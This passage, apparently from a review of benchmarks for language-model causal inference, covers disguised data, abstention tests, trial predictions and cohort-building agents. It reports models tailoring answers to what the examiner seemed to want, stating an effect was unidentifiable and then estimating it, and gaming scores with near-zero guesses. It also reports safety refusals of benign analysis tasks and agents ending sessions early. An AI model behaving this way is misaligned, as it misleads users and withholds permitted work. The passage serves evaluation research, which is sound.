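They tested each level on 20 disguised samples per survey. Only oci-agent was reasonably accurate. Models that wrote their own code, with or without the instruction about method, weren't reliably closer to the true value than an answer of zero. At the lowest level, the estimates were only weakly related to the shift and didn't center on the true value. The team concluded that the model was making up numbers rather than recalling them.

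Even oci-agent had a median error of 19% with the CPS and 52% with the PSID. For a true effect of $1,794, these errors would be about $340 and $930, respectively.

After the analysis, the model plays a second role as the tool's reviewer. In 19 of the 20 samples, the reviewer did not certify the PSID result because too few people in the survey resembled the trainees, a problem called poor overlap. This may be the most encouraging result in the study, because a typical error of 52% is too large to act on. On 231 invented datasets, the 192 estimates the reviewer approved were clearly more accurate than the 39 it rejected.

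The team that built oci-agent also designed these tests and chose what to compare it with. However well they are disguised, the job-training data may suit the tool's established methods unusually well, because statisticians have used these data to try out adjustment methods for decades. The team's main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models that are now available may need less help.

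### What a disguise hides and what it costs

Adding dollars works for earnings, but death is a yes-or-no outcome. For deaths, the examiner can pick a random quarter of the treated patients who died and record them as survivors. This cuts the risk under treatment by a quarter in every group, so it also cuts the true risk ratio by a quarter. The ratio for the useless drug that healthy patients preferred would fall from 1.0 to 0.75, and a model that recognized the drug and answered "no effect" from memory would be wrong.

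Researchers can also hide names to measure how much a model relies on memory. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) asked Claude to rank genes as targets for cancer drugs, using only a table of measurements. With real names in the colorectal cancer table, Claude ranked the gene KRAS first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability", which wasn't in the table. When a code replaced the name, KRAS came fifth.

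Across four cancers, hiding the names changed 16% of the top-20 picks. The figure was 10% for leukemia, where the measurements clearly favored some genes, and 25% for a brain cancer where they didn't. Four cancers are too few to establish a pattern, but a model that fills gaps in weak data from memory would be particularly worrying in observational research. Two runs with identical names might also differ a little, so an examiner should measure that variation before attributing all of the change to memory.

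Numbers, like names, can reveal what the data describe. Cuccarese points out that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS. Similarly, a file on 70,533 nurses would identify the hormone study whatever its columns were called. One check is to ask a model to identify the source of the disguised data. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to score disguised descriptions on a scale where 0 meant that the source was unidentifiable, 3 that the field was recognizable and 5 that a plausible identification was possible. A separate score measured how far the descriptions revealed the causal answer.

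Disguising a dataset thoroughly can remove information that an analyst needs. For example, an analyst who doesn't know what X7 measures can't decide whether to adjust for it. As a compromise, *DMCD* (2026) renamed the variables X1, X2 and so on, and rewrote their descriptions in different words with the same meaning. Its system still worked, so it probably wasn't relying on remembered wording, though it could have been using remembered facts about the subject.

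For a medical dataset, it makes sense to keep the names of ordinary variables such as age and smoking, and to disguise the drug, the study and anything else that identifies the result. Human experts should then analyse both the named and the disguised versions. If they also do worse without the names, some of the model's drop in performance comes from missing context rather than its inability to recall the answer.

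### Invented data and new findings

CausalDS uses invented data, so the model has no published answer to recall and the examiner knows the true effect exactly. But invented data contain only the problems their designers thought to include, while real records have miscoded diagnoses, patients who move away and unknown confounders.

A model can also score well on invented data by guessing. On one public set where the true differences between groups were close to zero, a model with only a prompt had a smaller average error than oci-agent (0.059 against 0.103). The prompted model's answers were almost unrelated to the true values, but they were all near zero. Examiners can avoid this by varying the true effect widely.

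Findings published after a model's training are more realistic. Srivastava and colleagues look for new studies that contain a causal graph, then use the studies' own data or generate matching data. Three of their four graphs came from medical research on Alzheimer's disease and COVID-19, and the fourth described bus delays in Sweden.

The main drawback of such a test is that it goes out of date. Each new model has a later training cutoff, so Srivastava and colleagues recommend making new tests from each year's papers. A graph may still be usable after it enters the training data. GPT-4 Turbo came out after all four graphs were public and scored about the same as earlier models, perhaps because so few web pages mention the graphs. A model would be more likely to memorise the results of a major drug trial, because news sites report them within hours. An agent with internet access could look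 them up even if the trial had finished the day before.

A trial usually follows years of smaller studies, so a model trained on them could often guess the direction of a new result. The examiner should ask for that guess before supplying any data, and give credit only for what the analysis adds.

### Predicting a trial before it reports

The surest way to rule out recall is to ask the model for the answer before anybody knows it. The examiner chooses a trial that is still running, has the model analyze existing records and register its estimate, and compares that estimate with the trial's result when it comes out. An emulation of RECOVERY, the large COVID-19 treatment trial, can't rule out recall this way because the trial's results are already public.

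Two teams of human researchers have made such predictions, using insurance claims to predict the result of PRONOUNCE, a trial that compared the prostate cancer drugs degarelix and leuprolide in men with heart disease. Wallach, Deng and colleagues (2021) warned in *Real-world Cardiovascular Outcomes Associated With Degarelix vs Leuprolide for Prostate Cancer Treatment* that researchers who emulate a finished trial can let its known result influence their choices. Merola, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2022) reported the RCT-DUPLICATE prediction in *Real-World Evidence Prediction of a Phase IV Oncology Trial*. They registered their protocol and obtained their main result on May 24, 2021, and the trial's results became public on August 30.

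| Hazard ratio, degarelix against leuprolide | Heart attack, stroke or death | Death from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wallach and colleagues | 1.18 (0.86–1.61) | 1.48 (1.01–2.18) |
| Merola and colleagues | 1.35 (0.94–1.93) | 1.41 (0.90–2.21) |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) | 0.84 (0.32–2.18) |

Both teams' predictions came close to the trial's result on the main outcome, but the trial was a weak check. *Assessment and Mitigation of Cardiovascular Risk for Prostate Cancer Patients* reports that it enrolled 544 of a planned 900 men, and that only 26 of them had a heart attack or stroke or died. For deaths alone, both teams predicted harm and the trial's estimate was in the opposite direction, although chance could explain the difference. Both teams had warned that claims data leave out important signs of how advanced the cancer is. A model that gave the same warning before the result came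 out would deserve credit.

A prediction also has to name one main analysis. In Wallach and colleagues' data, 722 of the 1,113 men who started degarelix later switched to leuprolide. Their main analysis kept these men in the degarelix group and found a ratio of 1.18. When the researchers counted men only until they switched, the ratio rose to 1.58, which was statistically significant. If a model registered both ratios, its prediction could be counted as correct almost whatever the trial found.

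GRADE compared four drugs for people whose diabetes needed more than metformin. In *Emulating the GRADE trial using real world data*, Deng, Polley and colleagues (2022) predicted that liraglutide would control blood sugar better than glimepiride (a hazard ratio of 0.57 for losing control) or sitagliptin (0.55). They dropped the fourth drug, insulin glargine, because only 251 eligible patients in their records had started it. In *A conversation with David M. Nathan*, one of the trial's leaders says that liraglutide and glargine were both significantly but "modestly" more effective than the other two drugs. The emulation was right about liraglutide, though it may have exaggerated the benefit, and it made no prediction about glargine. An examiner should count an omission like this separately from a wrong answer, because it was reasonable not to estimate glargine's effect from 251 patients.

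Deng and colleagues finished their analysis before the GRADE trial was published, but researchers often present trial results at conferences first. A Dutch congress report, *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, summarizes GRADE's findings. The deadline for a model's prediction should be when the results are first made public, whether at a conference or in a press release.

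Even human researchers rarely predict a trial's result before it is known. *Emulations of oncology trials using real-world data*, a review of cancer studies, found only one emulation with a preregistered protocol. Many trials can't be predicted from records because they test drugs that doctors don't yet prescribe. Wallach and colleagues cite an estimate that existing data could have addressed only 15% of the American trials published in leading journals in 2017.

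Their emulation took about a year. An agent might need far less time, but the trial would still take just as long, and by the time it finished, newer models would probably have replaced the agent. An examiner could register predictions for dozens of trials at once and accept that some of the trials will stop early, as PRONOUNCE did. In the meantime, the examiner can use disguised and invented data to score models within days.

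### When the model should remember

A woman who asks whether hormones will protect her heart wants the best available answer, and much of that comes from trials. A model that ignored the Women's Health Initiative and used only the nurses' questionnaires would give her bad advice. Recalling the trial would also help with digoxin, because the trial gives good reason to doubt the analyses of the British records, all of which made the drug look deadly.

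The test's designers therefore have to state which ability it measures. If the task is to estimate an effect from the supplied data alone, a recited answer should fail even when it's correct. But a model asked to advise a patient should lose marks for leaving out a relevant trial. A single score that combines both tasks is hard to interpret, because a model that recalls studies well but analyses data poorly could get the same total as one that analyses well but recalls little.

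An examiner can also test whether a model keeps its analysis of the data separate from recalled knowledge, for example by keeping the drug's real name but altering the outcomes so that the data contradict a famous trial. A good answer would give the estimate from the data, note that the trial's result was different and suggest possible reasons. Claude's remark about KRAS would have been acceptable if Claude had said that it was background knowledge and the task had allowed such knowledge.

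## Testing whether a model notices that the data cannot support a causal answer

A model that works only from the data, and not from memory, can still make the mistake of answering a question that can't be answered from that data. If a hospital never recorded who was ill, for example, the model should decline to say whether a drug works. A test can check for this only if it includes some unanswerable questions.

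### Tests in which every question had an answer

The best-known early tests left out questions that the data cannot answer. CLadder, from 2023, has about 10,000 short causal puzzles. According to Leban and colleagues, its designers wrote the puzzles from templates, gave the model every probability it needed and made sure that each puzzle had a solution. Corr2Cause, from the same period, has about 400,000 artificial items on the direction of cause and effect. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the benchmarks that give no credit for an informed refusal.

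CausalPitfalls, the 2025 benchmark behind the "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar" drinks, came closer to real analysis because the models received data. Du and colleagues wrote 75 questions on 15 challenges, which fall into six categories:

- confounding and other misleading associations, including selection bias
- experiments and the estimation of effects
- counterfactuals, or what would have happened otherwise
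- mediation, where an effect passes through an intermediate variable
- working out which variable causes which
- whether a result carries over to other people, places or times

For each challenge they drew causal graphs, turned the arrows into equations and generated five datasets of more than 500 rows. They chose the numbers in the equations, so they knew the true effects. One confounding challenge uses Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment looks helpful overall but harms both younger and older patients. The selection challenge uses Berkson's paradox, which made academic and sporting talent look negatively correlated in the selective school.

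Each question comes in five versions with fewer and fewer hints. The easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. GPT-4o marked the answers against a hidden rubric, and three statisticians re-marked 150 of them as a check. The easiest version also tells the model what to report, such as adjusted rates with confidence intervals, so a model could score lower on the hardest version partly because it wasn't told what the rubric required.

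Du and colleagues tested ten models in two ways. The model either answered directly from the raw data or wrote code to analyze the data and then interpreted the output. Using code raised scores substantially in every category and made the models' scores more similar. Without code, all the models did worst on mediation and on whether results carry over to other settings. Part of the improvement from code probably has little to do with causal reasoning, since few people could work out adjusted rates by reading 500 rows of numbers either.

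Du and colleagues included one extra case that did call for restraint. They showed the models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures revealed a bias in favor of men. On careful analysis, the figures provide no statistical evidence of bias in any discipline. Every model got this wrong, either by blaming bias for the difference in raw success rates or by diagnosing Simpson's paradox. In the Simpson's paradox items, however, the data include the confounder, so a model that never declined to answer could still do well by using it.

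### How to build a question that has no answer

CausalDS, from 2026, makes declining part of the test. Leban and colleagues generate each of its "scenes" in several steps:

1. A program draws a causal graph from a set of standard shapes, sometimes joining two or three together. Some of the variables may be hidden from the analyst.
2. A language model gives the variables names from a real field, such as farming or medicine. A second check rejects names that would suggest an arrow the graph doesn't have.
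3. The language model writes a story about the variables, and another check compares the story with the graph.
4. The program attaches an equation to each variable and generates a table of data.
5. In harder versions, the program replaces some columns with several noisy measurements of the same thing. The true values appear in only a small share of the rows, as few as 4% in the hardest version.

Because the program drew the graph, software can determine whether the effect is identifiable, meaning that an analyst could in principle compute it from the data. If the effect isn't identifiable, the only correct answer is to abstain. The noisy measurements in the last step make an effect harder to estimate but don't change whether it is identifiable.

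Leban and colleagues gave twelve models two exams, three times each. The "realistic" exam has 100 questions, and its mix of question types is modeled partly on published studies. Abstaining is the correct response to 16 of them, and to 56 of the 200 questions on the hard exam. Abstaining on an answerable question counts as a failure. The models could run code but had no internet access.

### The irrigation subsidy

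In one scene, farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. A farmer irrigates if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Irrigation washes away topsoil. Permeability, which nobody has measured, also affects erosion directly.

The question is which recorded variables an analyst must leave out of the adjustment when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. The model can list them, answer that no adjustment works but some other method would identify the effect, or give the correct answer, that the effect isn't identifiable at all.

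The first special answer is tempting because the subsidy is an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes who irrigates and affects erosion in no other way. Suppose none of the fields are irrigated at first, and a large subsidy then leads farmers to irrigate only the half with permeable subsoil. If erosion rises by an average of 1 ton per hectare across all the fields, irrigation must have added an average of 2 tons per hectare on the permeable ones.

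But farmers with impermeable subsoil never irrigate, whatever the subsidy, so the data don't show what irrigation would do on their land. The average effect across all fields would be 1 ton if irrigation added nothing there and 4 tons if it added 6, and the data would be identical in both cases. The subsidy can reveal the effect only on fields where it changed the farmer's decision, so it can't answer a question about all fields.

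GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly in all three runs. GPT-5.5 did so in two runs and Claude Fable 5.1 in one. Seven models, including GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered in all three that another method would work.

The models' written reasoning shows that they reached the wrong answer in different ways. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy reveals the effect for only some fields, but then tried to guess what the examiner wanted and decided that "the problem might not be that nuanced". Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear and added up, an assumption that isn't in the story.

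Gemini 3.1 Pro began with the same mistake and corrected it, but for a weak reason. It ruled out the simple linear model because farmers irrigate only above a threshold. Even with a threshold, irrigation could still have the same effect on every field, and the subsidy would then identify the average effect. The subsidy doesn't identify it here because nothing in the story implies that the effect is the same on every field. An examiner who records only the final answer would miss that Gemini's reason was weak and Kimi's was sound.

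### Good at reading the story, uneven at declining

These mistakes don't come from misreading the stories. On the realistic exam's 17 graph-drawing questions, the twelve models drew the causal graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. Three of the six failures were safety refusals by Claude Fable 5.1 on one scene.

The models differed much more in judging whether the effect was identifiable. The table gives their success on answerable questions that Leban and colleagues graded only as right or wrong, and on decisions to abstain. The abstention figures cover all the unanswerable questions, plus any answerable ones that the model wrongly declined to answer.

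| | Realistic: answerable | Realistic: abstention | Hard: answerable | Hard: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% | 78% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 73% | 64% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% | 79% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 59% | 88% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 52% | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 48% | 85% | 83% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% | 82% | 67% |
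| Kimi K3 | 96% | 34% | 86% | 49% |

On the realistic exam, several models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones, with GPT-6 Astra the clear exception. The exam has only sixteen unanswerable questions, too few to rank the models in the middle of the table. Safety refusals count as failures, which lowers Claude Fable 5.1's scores on this exam. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues first removed 67 of the 686 candidate scenes because they had triggered such refusals.

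How a question is asked can matter as much as the scene. On the hard exam, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained correctly 88% of the time when the question was about identification itself, such as whether the effect was identifiable, but only 52% of the time when it asked for the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 79% to 36%. Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, did somewhat better when asked for the effect. These results come from only eight questions about identification and 22 that asked for the effect, but the gaps for Opus and Gemini are large.

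In one scene Opus wrote that the effect wasn't identifiable without further assumptions, then estimated it anyway. It used an instrument that explained 0.6% of the variation in treatment and justified the estimate by assuming that the effect was the same for everyone. People who want to know a drug's effect usually ask for it without first asking whether it is identifiable. A test in which models only classify questions as answerable or unanswerable could therefore make some models look much safer than they are.

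Working longer didn't help either. On the hard exam, models used a median of 116,000 tokens (the word fragments they read and write) when they answered an unanswerable question, compared with 26,000 when they correctly declined. Much of the extra work went into carefully estimating something that couldn't be determined from the data.

### Two opposite mistakes

In about three in ten attempts at the unanswerable questions across both exams, the twelve models answered that the effect was identifiable. Of these 796 errors, 502 came from scenes built around an instrumental variable, like the irrigation scene. The models seem to have learned that instruments solve hidden confounding, but many failed to account for which effect the instrument identifies.

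The opposite mistake, declining an answerable question, happened mostly in scenes with a structure called the front door. Suppose a hidden trait affects both whether people smoke and whether they get cancer, so that comparing smokers with non-smokers is misleading. The analyst can still work out the effect of smoking on cancer if smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, the tar can be measured, and the hidden trait doesn't affect the tar directly. The analyst first estimates how much smoking raises tar, then how much tar raises the risk of cancer among people who smoke equally. The hidden trait doesn't distort either estimate, so the analyst can combine them to get the effect of smoking on cancer.

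On the hard exam's 30 front-door questions, many models identified the hidden common cause and wrongly answered that the data could not support a causal conclusion. Readers who dismiss every observational study as confounded make a less technical version of the same mistake. The average pass rate was 41%. GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of the questions and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 83%, but Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, passed only 4%.

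A third structure gives the analyst two noisy measurements of a hidden confounder, which aren't enough to identify the effect under CausalDS's rules. Ten of the twelve models correctly abstained on more than 92% of those questions. A single abstention score can therefore depend heavily on which structures the test includes. Most models would score well on a test made up mostly of noisy-measurement questions but poorly on one made up mostly of instrument questions.

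### Confidence intervals that miss

Abstaining is the extreme case of admitting uncertainty. Even when an effect is identifiable, a model can report its estimate with too much precision. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect about 95% of the time. Leban and colleagues checked 2,231 intervals that the twelve models gave for causal effects, and only 39% contained the true effect.

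The noisy measurements explain much of this, but not all. When the models had direct measurements of every variable they needed, 79% of their intervals contained the true effect, compared with 29% in the hardest version. GLM 5.3 did best across the versions, and GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B did worst.

Leban and colleagues classed 72.5% of the 1,358 intervals that missed the true effect as centered on roughly the right value but too narrow, and nearly all the rest as centered on a wrong estimate. The typical too-narrow interval needed to be 2.7 times as wide to reach the true effect. For GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B, it needed to be between six and eight times as wide.

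However, an estimate of a small effect can count as "roughly the right value" even when it misses most of the effect. In one scene the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". The estimate missed 86% of the effect, but Leban and colleagues class it as acceptable because its relative error was about 0.09, below their limit of 0.25. The 0.09 matches the size of the error divided by one plus the size of the true effect (0.104 ÷ 1.121). By this rule, any estimate between −0.40 and 0.16 would have been acceptable, including one with the wrong sign.

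All eight leading models missed the true effect in every run of that scene. They chose a suitable method, but the noisy measurements had weakened the relationship it relied on. An interval that allows only for chance error doesn't account for that problem. Leban and colleagues found that 95% of the failed analyses they examined used standard interval methods, and the successful ones used the same methods in similar proportions.

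Evaluators should therefore check how often a model's intervals contain the true effect, and whether knowing the true effect would have changed a decision based on the estimate. In this scene, a reader would have wrongly concluded that the treatment made almost no difference.

### Why two scores rank the models differently

The CausalDS leaderboard has a pass rate and a composite score, which rank the top models differently. On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra has the highest pass rate but only the fourth-best composite score. GLM 5.3 is fifth on pass rate and first on the composite.

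| Hard exam | Pass rate | Numerical error | Composite (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85% | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 1.26 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 3.17 | 1.42 |

The pass rate covers the questions marked right or wrong, including those that call for abstention. The composite adds the other questions:

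composite = (share of right-or-wrong questions) × (1 − pass rate) + (share of numerical questions) × (numerical error) + (share of list and graph questions) × (error on lists and graphs)

The first and last errors can't exceed 1, but the numerical error can. It includes a score for each interval, which Leban and colleagues calculate like this for a 95% interval around an effect:

interval score = (width + 40 × distance by which the interval misses) ÷ (1 + size of the true effect)

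Suppose the true effect is 1. An interval from 0.5 to 1.1 contains it and scores 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3. An interval from 0.5 to 0.9 just misses it and scores (0.4 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.2, more than seven times as bad. The 4 is a penalty for missing, meant to stop models from gaining by reporting intervals that are too narrow. Leban and colleagues cap each score at 10 so that one very bad score can't dominate the total.

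As a result, interval scores account for much of the composite score. Only about 0.05 of GPT-6 Astra's 0.73 on the hard exam comes from questions it got wrong outright, and almost all the rest is numerical error. The order at the top also depends on how the examiner summarizes the interval scores. If Leban and colleagues had used the median instead of the average, GLM 5.3 would have dropped from first to fourth and Claude Fable 5.1 would have come first.

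Neither number measures whether a model declines the right questions. The pass rate comes closer, but it mixes abstentions with ordinary right answers. An examiner who cares about unanswerable questions should report both how often the model answered them and how often it declined questions it could have answered.

### What a good refusal contains

CausalDS accepts a bare "not identifiable", so a model can get full credit by guessing. CausalT5k requires more than that answer. Geng and colleagues assembled its 5,147 cases with the help of 40 students from fields including medicine, economics and computer science. Each case describes a situation in 150 to 300 words and includes a causal claim. Some cases contain one of ten traps, such as confounding or reverse causation, and others describe one of eight designs that count as sound in the benchmark, such as a randomized trial.

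Geng and colleagues report one score for accepting valid claims and another for rejecting invalid ones. In one group of cases, a model that refuses must also name the problem, ask for the missing information that would settle it, and decline to endorse the claim until someone supplies that information, so saying "more research is needed" doesn't count.

A good refusal in the case of the useless drug might read: "Healthier patients may have been more likely to take the drug. Did the hospital record how ill each patient was beforehand? Without that record, the lower death rate doesn't show that the drug saves lives." The third step matters because a model can name the problem and then endorse the claim anyway. Geng and colleagues report that some of the models they tested did this, and that some were too skeptical of sound evidence.

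At least one entry on the list of sound designs is doubtful. Studies that find a plausible mechanism and a larger effect at higher doses are included, but confounding can also produce that pattern, for example if doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. A model that declined to accept such a study might be right, so an examiner using these cases should check that the description rules out confounding.

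### Nine models, all disqualified

*CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, August 2026) tested nine models on 80 scenarios built from NHANES, an American survey of health and nutrition. In 20 of the scenarios, called negative controls, the right answer was that there was no causal relationship. Any model that claimed one in any of these controls was disqualified from the main rankings. All nine were disqualified, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the much older GPT-4o.

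Gao and colleagues conclude that current models aren't yet reliable for causal inference in epidemiology and lack genuine causal reasoning. The disqualification rule can't support such a broad conclusion, because a model fails whether it gets one control wrong or all 20. A model with a 90% chance of handling each control correctly would have only a 12% chance of getting through all of them. If nine such models made their mistakes independently, there would still be about a 31% chance that every one of them failed. The result makes it unlikely that most of the models were nearly perfect, but it doesn't show whether a model is usually right or usually wrong.

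The controls also test something slightly different from abstention. "There is no causal relationship" is a claim about the world, which a survey that examines each person once can seldom prove. A careful model might answer that the data can't show whether there is an effect. A test should separate "no effect" from "cannot tell", because a patient deciding whether to stop a drug could reasonably act on the first but not the second.

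### Invented stories and real studies

The main weakness of CausalDS as a substitute for real research is that its stories reveal too much. The irrigation story includes the hidden cause, what it affects and the fact that nobody has measured it. A real file of farm records would have no column for permeability, and the analyst would have to know enough about soil to notice that it was missing. Likewise, the British heart failure records came with no story explaining how the missing grades of severity would affect the estimate for digoxin.

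The near-perfect graphs therefore show that the stories were clear, and are not evidence that models could work out the causal structure of a real study. A failure on CausalDS is more informative than a success, because a model that answers an unanswerable question does so even after reading about the hidden cause. Declining to answer shows only that a model can reason correctly about a problem once someone has pointed it out.

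Real studies also rarely divide neatly into answerable and unanswerable ones. In the published material that Leban and colleagues used to design their realistic exam, 99.6% of the questions counted as identifiable, since researchers tend to publish problems they think they can solve. The team had to add unanswerable questions. Yet almost any observational study could have an unmeasured confounder, so a model that applied CausalDS's strict standard to real research would decline to draw causal conclusions from nearly all of it, including the many emulations whose results came close to those of their trials.

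When an effect isn't identifiable, a good analyst can still give a range of possible effects, or estimate the effect under a stated assumption and work out how badly that assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. CausalDS gives no credit for a range in these cases. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that their abstention questions test whether a model adopts the benchmark's standard, which is not the only defensible one.

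The story used to present a problem can also affect whether a model answers it. In a small check, Leban and colleagues told each of ten problems with four different stories, keeping the graph and the numbers the same. Kimi K2.6's answers barely changed on nine of them. On the tenth, a front-door problem, it wrongly declined to answer under two of the stories but not the other two. Qwen 3.6 35B, a smaller model, wrongly declined under the same two stories. Something in their wording apparently made the question look unanswerable, so an examiner should tell the same problem in several ways before drawing conclusions about a model's judgment.

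A test can get closer to real research by starting with a dataset that contains the important confounder and making a second copy without it. The simulation based on the British heart failure records did something similar by hiding two of the confounders. An examiner could give a model both versions in separate sessions, without mentioning what is missing. The model should adjust for the confounder and answer when it has the full data, but when it has the reduced data, it should name the missing variable and either decline or say how much its absence could change the result. If the model gets credit only for handling both versions correctly, it will score zero if it always answers or always declines.

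The examiner would have to keep the variables' ordinary names so that the model could notice that one is missing. Experts would also need to agree in advance that the missing variable matters and that no other column can stand in for it. This takes more work than generating a story, but it tests whether the model can find the omission by itself.

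## Testing whether a model can build an emulated trial from patient records

The job-training data and the invented data in CausalDS come as tidy tables, but hospital records don't. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, the data dictionary for the main health records alone covers more than 150 tables and 2,000 fields. Before anyone can estimate an effect, someone has to write a program that finds the right people in those tables and works out when each one started treatment.

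A model can therefore write an excellent protocol and then carry out a different study. *Information Set Emulation* (2026) distinguishes the written protocol from how it is carried out in health records, which may not support the estimand at all.

### From protocol to cohort

Suppose a protocol compares drugs A and B in hospital patients whose kidneys are healthy when they take their first dose, and counts deaths over the next month. An agent has to turn it into a cohort, the list of patients the study will follow:

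1. **Find the right tables.** A hospital may record the same drug when a doctor orders it, when the pharmacy supplies it and when a nurse gives it.
2. **Link the patients.** One person can have several identification numbers and many hospital stays. If the agent joins patients to their blood tests carelessly, each patient appears once per test, so the sickest patients count the most.
3. **Fix the treatment groups and time zero.** This has to come before eligibility, because "healthy kidneys" means nothing until the agent knows on which date to check them.
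4. **Apply the eligibility rules** as of that date.
5. **Define the outcome and follow-up.** Deaths at home may be in a different table from deaths in hospital, or missing altogether.

A database will run a badly chosen query without returning an error. If the agent uses the table of medication orders, for example, it will count patients as treated even if their doctors cancelled the order before the first dose. But a protocol about the decision to prescribe should probably use orders, so an examiner needs the protocol to mark the agent's choice.

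Wrong dates can distort the result even more. Suppose 1,000 similar patients take each drug, all with healthy kidneys at the first dose. Drug A then causes kidney failure in some of them, so 200 patients on A develop it, compared with 100 on B. Of the patients with kidney failure, 40% die, compared with 5% of the rest. The hospital's billing table gives every diagnosis the date of admission, so an agent that uses this table to exclude people with earlier kidney failure will remove all 300 patients whose kidneys failed after the first dose.

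| Date the agent uses for kidney failure | Deaths on drug A | Deaths on drug B | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) | 1.41 |
| Admission, from the billing table | 40 of 800 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 1.00 |

A harmful drug now looks harmless, and nothing in the final table would make a reader suspicious. The program ran, and the cohort is a believable size.

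### Twenty-four protocols in four synthetic databases

Li, Feng and colleagues built VTBenchmark to test for this kind of mistake. They also built VirtualTrialHarness, a software layer that gives a language model instructions, tracks its decisions and checks its output. The benchmark has 24 protocols, which combine four medical fields with six kinds of difficulty, such as tables with similar names or events that staff recorded late.

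Each protocol appears in four synthetic databases. The simple one has 32 tables with clear sources. Two others have 128 tables each, one with competing sources for the same fact and the other with ambiguous dates. The largest has 1,024 tables, but a correct solution never needs more than six of them.

The model has to produce five things: a list of patients with their treatment group and time zero, a yes or no for every eligibility rule, the final list of eligible patients, a count for each rule, and the number of patients left after each step. An attempt succeeds only if all five match the reference. Checking individual patients matters because two cohorts of the same size can contain different people. Li, Feng and colleagues also ran each finished program, unchanged, on a copy of the database with new patient numbers, so a program that just listed the right patients by number would fail.

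They gave the model, GPT-5.1, four levels of guidance, with two attempts per protocol in each database:

| Guidance | Simple database | Three complex databases |
|---|---|---|
| The schema: tables, columns and how they connect | 33 of 48 (69%) | 0 of 144 (0%) |
| Data dictionary and other descriptive documents | 13 of 48 (27%) | 0 of 144 (0%) |
| Written local procedures, which the model searched | 45 of 48 (94%) | 87 of 144 (60.4%) |
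| The same procedures, selected for each step by VirtualTrialHarness | 44 of 48 (92%) | 137 of 144 (95.1%) |

A local procedure might cover how to tell an order from a dose a nurse gave, or which date to use for a laboratory result. In the complex databases, supplying the right procedure at the right step raised success by 35 percentage points (interval 25 to 44) compared with letting the model search for it. It made no real difference in the simple database, where there were few chances to make mistakes.

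The zero scores are weaker evidence against the models than they look, because a schema can show that a hospital has three tables of drug records but often can't show which one the hospital's analysts trust. A skilled programmer new to the hospital would probably have failed many of these tasks too. GPT-5.1 also ran with its reasoning turned off, and newer models might find more of the answers by inspecting the data.

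The 95.1% also needs some caution because it comes from a second attempt, after the researchers had clarified one requirement, such as the source of treatment data or the event that sets time zero. Every model got this clarification automatically, so the test doesn't measure whether a model notices that a protocol is ambiguous and asks about it. The clarification didn't help much overall. Across all four databases, VirtualTrialHarness went from 173 correct attempts out of 192 to 181, while searching fell from 140 to 132. VirtualTrialHarness fixed 19 failed attempts but spoiled 11 correct ones, so an examiner should mark the whole cohort again after any correction.

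The same team created the databases and the procedures for using them, though it didn't use the test protocols to improve the procedures or the system. Real hospitals are unlikely to have such complete instructions. On 13 real requests from Mayo Clinic doctors, the system selected 61% of the tables that human analysts had used with the procedures and 27% without them. We shouldn't expect 100%, because the doctors changed some requests while the analysts were working. The system also got all eight tasks right on MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, but the researchers had tuned its procedures on those same tasks.

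All of these scores are for building cohorts. None of them tests whether the model reached the right treatment effect.

### Reproducing 162 published studies

*Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (Li, He and colleagues, March 2026) introduced RWE-bench, which comes closer to testing a full analysis by asking agents to redo 162 published studies that used MIMIC-IV. The version of MIMIC-IV the paper used has about 300,000 patients from one Boston hospital.

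The agent gets a protocol made from the paper's methods section, with the results removed, and has to build the cohort and run the analysis. It then answers a multiple-choice question about each main finding, such as whether a group had a higher or lower risk of death. It gets the question about the numbers only if it chooses correctly, and it has one try at each question. A study counts as a success if every multiple-choice answer is right, every effect estimate and p-value agrees with the paper on statistical significance, and every effect estimate points in the same direction as the paper's.

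The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 39.9% of the studies. It did much better on individual questions, with 71% of the multiple-choice answers right and 60% of the effect estimates in agreement. Studies with more results offer more chances to fail, and on the 32 studies with the most results to check, the best score was 23%.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 31% of the studies with one set of software tools around it, 10% with another and 1% with a third. With the third, it often submitted its first answers, asked whether it should carry on, and ended the session. Stopping early is a problem for users, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 understands cohorts. All six models in the main test date from 2025 or earlier, so current models could probably score much higher.

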